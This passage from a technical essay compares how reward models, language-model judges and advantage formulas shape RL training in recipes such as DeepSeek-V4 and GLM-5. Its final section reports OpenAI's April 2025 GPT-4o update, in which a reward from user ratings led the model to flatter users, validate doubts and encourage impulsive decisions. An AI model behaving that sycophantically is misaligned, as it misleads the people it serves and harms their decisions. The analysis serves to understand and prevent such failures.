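Choosing the reward model is also partly guesswork. *Llama 2* treats reward model accuracy as one of the most important indicators of the final policy's quality and expects a better reward model, other things being equal, to lead directly to a better policy. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), however, found that different reward models led on different benchmarks and concluded, after repeated experiments, that the benchmarks don't accurately predict how well the trained policies perform. The gold-reward experiments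 with PPO and RLOO suggest the same.

### Written judgements as scores

DeepSeek's developers have moved towards language-model judges. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model itself judges answers to open-ended questions, using several votes. On RewardBench, taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%, which removed a fifth of the errors. Nearly half of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. The model probably makes many of the remaining mistakes consistently, so voting can't remove them.

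*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader that writes a judgement and derives numerical scores from it. The prompt instructs the model to name criteria that suit the request, weight them, analyse the responses and then give each response an integer score from 1 to 10. A 1 means the response doesn't meet the criteria at all, a 6 that it meets some parts and a 10 that it meets them perfectly. The prompt also includes an instruction to make the scoring "as strict as possible".

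These marks are tied to verbal descriptions, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, but the judge can weight the criteria differently from one judgement to the next. Suppose response A deserves 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and response B deserves 6 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A gets 7.1 and B gets 6.9, before rounding. With equal weights, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7.5. The default prompt presents several responses together, so one set of weights can apply to all of them. If the judge sees each response separately, it may use different weights for responses in the same group, which adds noise to their advantages.

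*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. Rules and test cases score tasks that are easy to verify. The policy itself grades the others using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. The developers claim that this gives highly robust scores and needs few human annotations. Their description of the method doesn't compare it with a scalar reward model or give the scale of the scores.

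A grader that shares its weights with the policy changes during training, unlike a frozen reward model. If it starts scoring every response one mark higher, subtracting the group mean removes the change. A growing preference for its own style would remain, and could reinforce itself because the same weights generate and score the responses.

### Two advantage formulas in GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a recipe that uses different formulas at different stages. For reasoning, its developers used GRPO's usual advantage, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, with 32 responses per group. Judge models or other evaluation systems graded each response pass or fail. The developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, which also removed the last way the overall scale of the rewards could affect the objective.

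*GLM-5* selects problems that the previous model solved rarely or never, which makes false positives especially harmful. Suppose all 32 responses to a problem are wrong and the judge passes 2% of wrong answers (an invented rate). The chance that at least one passes is 48%. If exactly one does, its advantage is 5.6 and the others get −0.18 each. Without the error, the group would have had no effect on training. The paper gives no error rates for the judges, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown.

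For tasks in which the model works as an agent, for example to fix software, the published objective subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

average over the group of (reward − group mean).

As printed, this is always zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. It must be shorthand for an objective that multiplies each difference by a log-probability, as a later formula in the same report does. The developers don't explain why they left out the division here but kept it for reasoning.

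One published recipe removes one source of noise from the scores. The isolated environments in which agents run code sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model, and counting a crash as a failure would penalise good work. The training program therefore records why each attempt failed and discards those that failed because of a crash. If more than half of the attempts in a group are still valid, the program repeats some of them to replace the discarded ones. Otherwise, it drops the group. Repeating attempts keeps the group size constant but counts some of them twice.

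A further stage, for general conversation, combines rules, scalar reward models and written judgements. *GLM-5* describes scalar reward models as having low variance but being easier to exploit, and written judgements as harder to exploit but more variable. This is close to the distinction between systematic error and score noise, though the paper offers it as a general observation, without measurements. It also doesn't describe how the three signals are combined in this stage. The paper calls factual correctness a prerequisite for style and empathy, but if the signals were simply added, a polished answer could make up for a factual error. A rule like Llama 2's threshold would prevent that.

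*GLM-5* also uses answers written by human experts as models of style, because optimising on machine-written text tends to produce wordy and formulaic answers. The paper doesn't specify whether these expert answers join the group of responses whose scores set the baseline. If one did and received a high score, it would raise the baseline for the policy's own responses.

| Recipe | Grader | Rescaling before the advantage | Advantage |
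|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | One reward model | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples | PPO |
| InstructGPT | One reward model | Human examples average 0 | PPO |
| *Llama 2* | Reward models for safety and helpfulness | Choice of one score, logit, whitening | PPO |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning | Judges and checkers, pass or fail | None given | Group mean and standard deviation |
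| *GLM-5*, agents | Checks in the environment | None given | Group mean only |
| *GLM-5*, conversation | Rules, reward models, written judgements | None given | Not given |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | Rules and the policy's own judgements | None given | GRPO |

### Combining policies instead of scores

Adding scores from different graders requires a common scale. *DeepSeek-V4* largely avoids this by training more than ten specialist models separately, each with reward signals for its own field, and then teaching a single model to imitate them. In this final stage, called on-policy distillation, the student writes responses and training minimises

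w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ · KL(π ‖ π₂) + …,

where π is the student, π₁ and π₂ are specialists, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. All the terms are now in the same unit, whatever scale each specialist's grader used.

The scale of the scores can return if two specialists teach the same prompt. Suppose each specialist is the optimal policy for its reward under a KL penalty, they share a reference model, and the weights sum to 1. The best student is then proportional to

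π_ref · exp(w₁ · r₁/β₁ + w₂ · r₂/β₂ + …).

This is also the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards, in which doubling one grader's scores doubles its influence. DeepSeek's program sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests that each sample has only one teacher. If so, the student's training never trades one grader off against another on the same prompt, but a specialist trained on larger scores may still have moved further from its starting point.

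*GLM-5* also ends with distillation, but its developers use the earlier stages of training as teachers and replace the advantage of each token with

log[π_teacher(token) / π_student(token)].

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student 50%, the advantage is +0.18. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student 10%, the advantage is −2.3. The developers use no scores in this stage, and they sample only one response per prompt because they don't need a group to estimate a baseline. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that using only the sampled token makes the gradient estimates noisy and often makes training unstable, so its developers compare the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, which takes more computation.

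### Defaults in training libraries

If a paper reports only "we used GRPO", its software's defaults may have determined how the scores were scaled. In their 2025 releases, the open-source libraries TRL, from Hugging Face, and verl divided GRPO's advantages by the group's standard deviation by default, though users could turn this off. When a developer supplied several reward functions, TRL added their outputs with equal weights before normalising, so the function with the widest spread had the most influence. OpenRLHF, another open-source library, normalised the reward model's scores only if users turned that option on. These defaults change between versions, so the algorithm's name isn't enough to reproduce a run.

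### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward signal can go wrong, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

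A new signal can weaken the old one's influence even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the new one adds 0.6. The sum favours flattery by 0.1, and an algorithm that normalises rewards within the group can turn that small lead into a full-sized advantage. Even if the new signal had nothing to do with flattery, it would reduce the old one's share of the total. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scales of its signals. Its account is also a diagnosis after the fact and includes no training run without the user ratings.

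Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please them.
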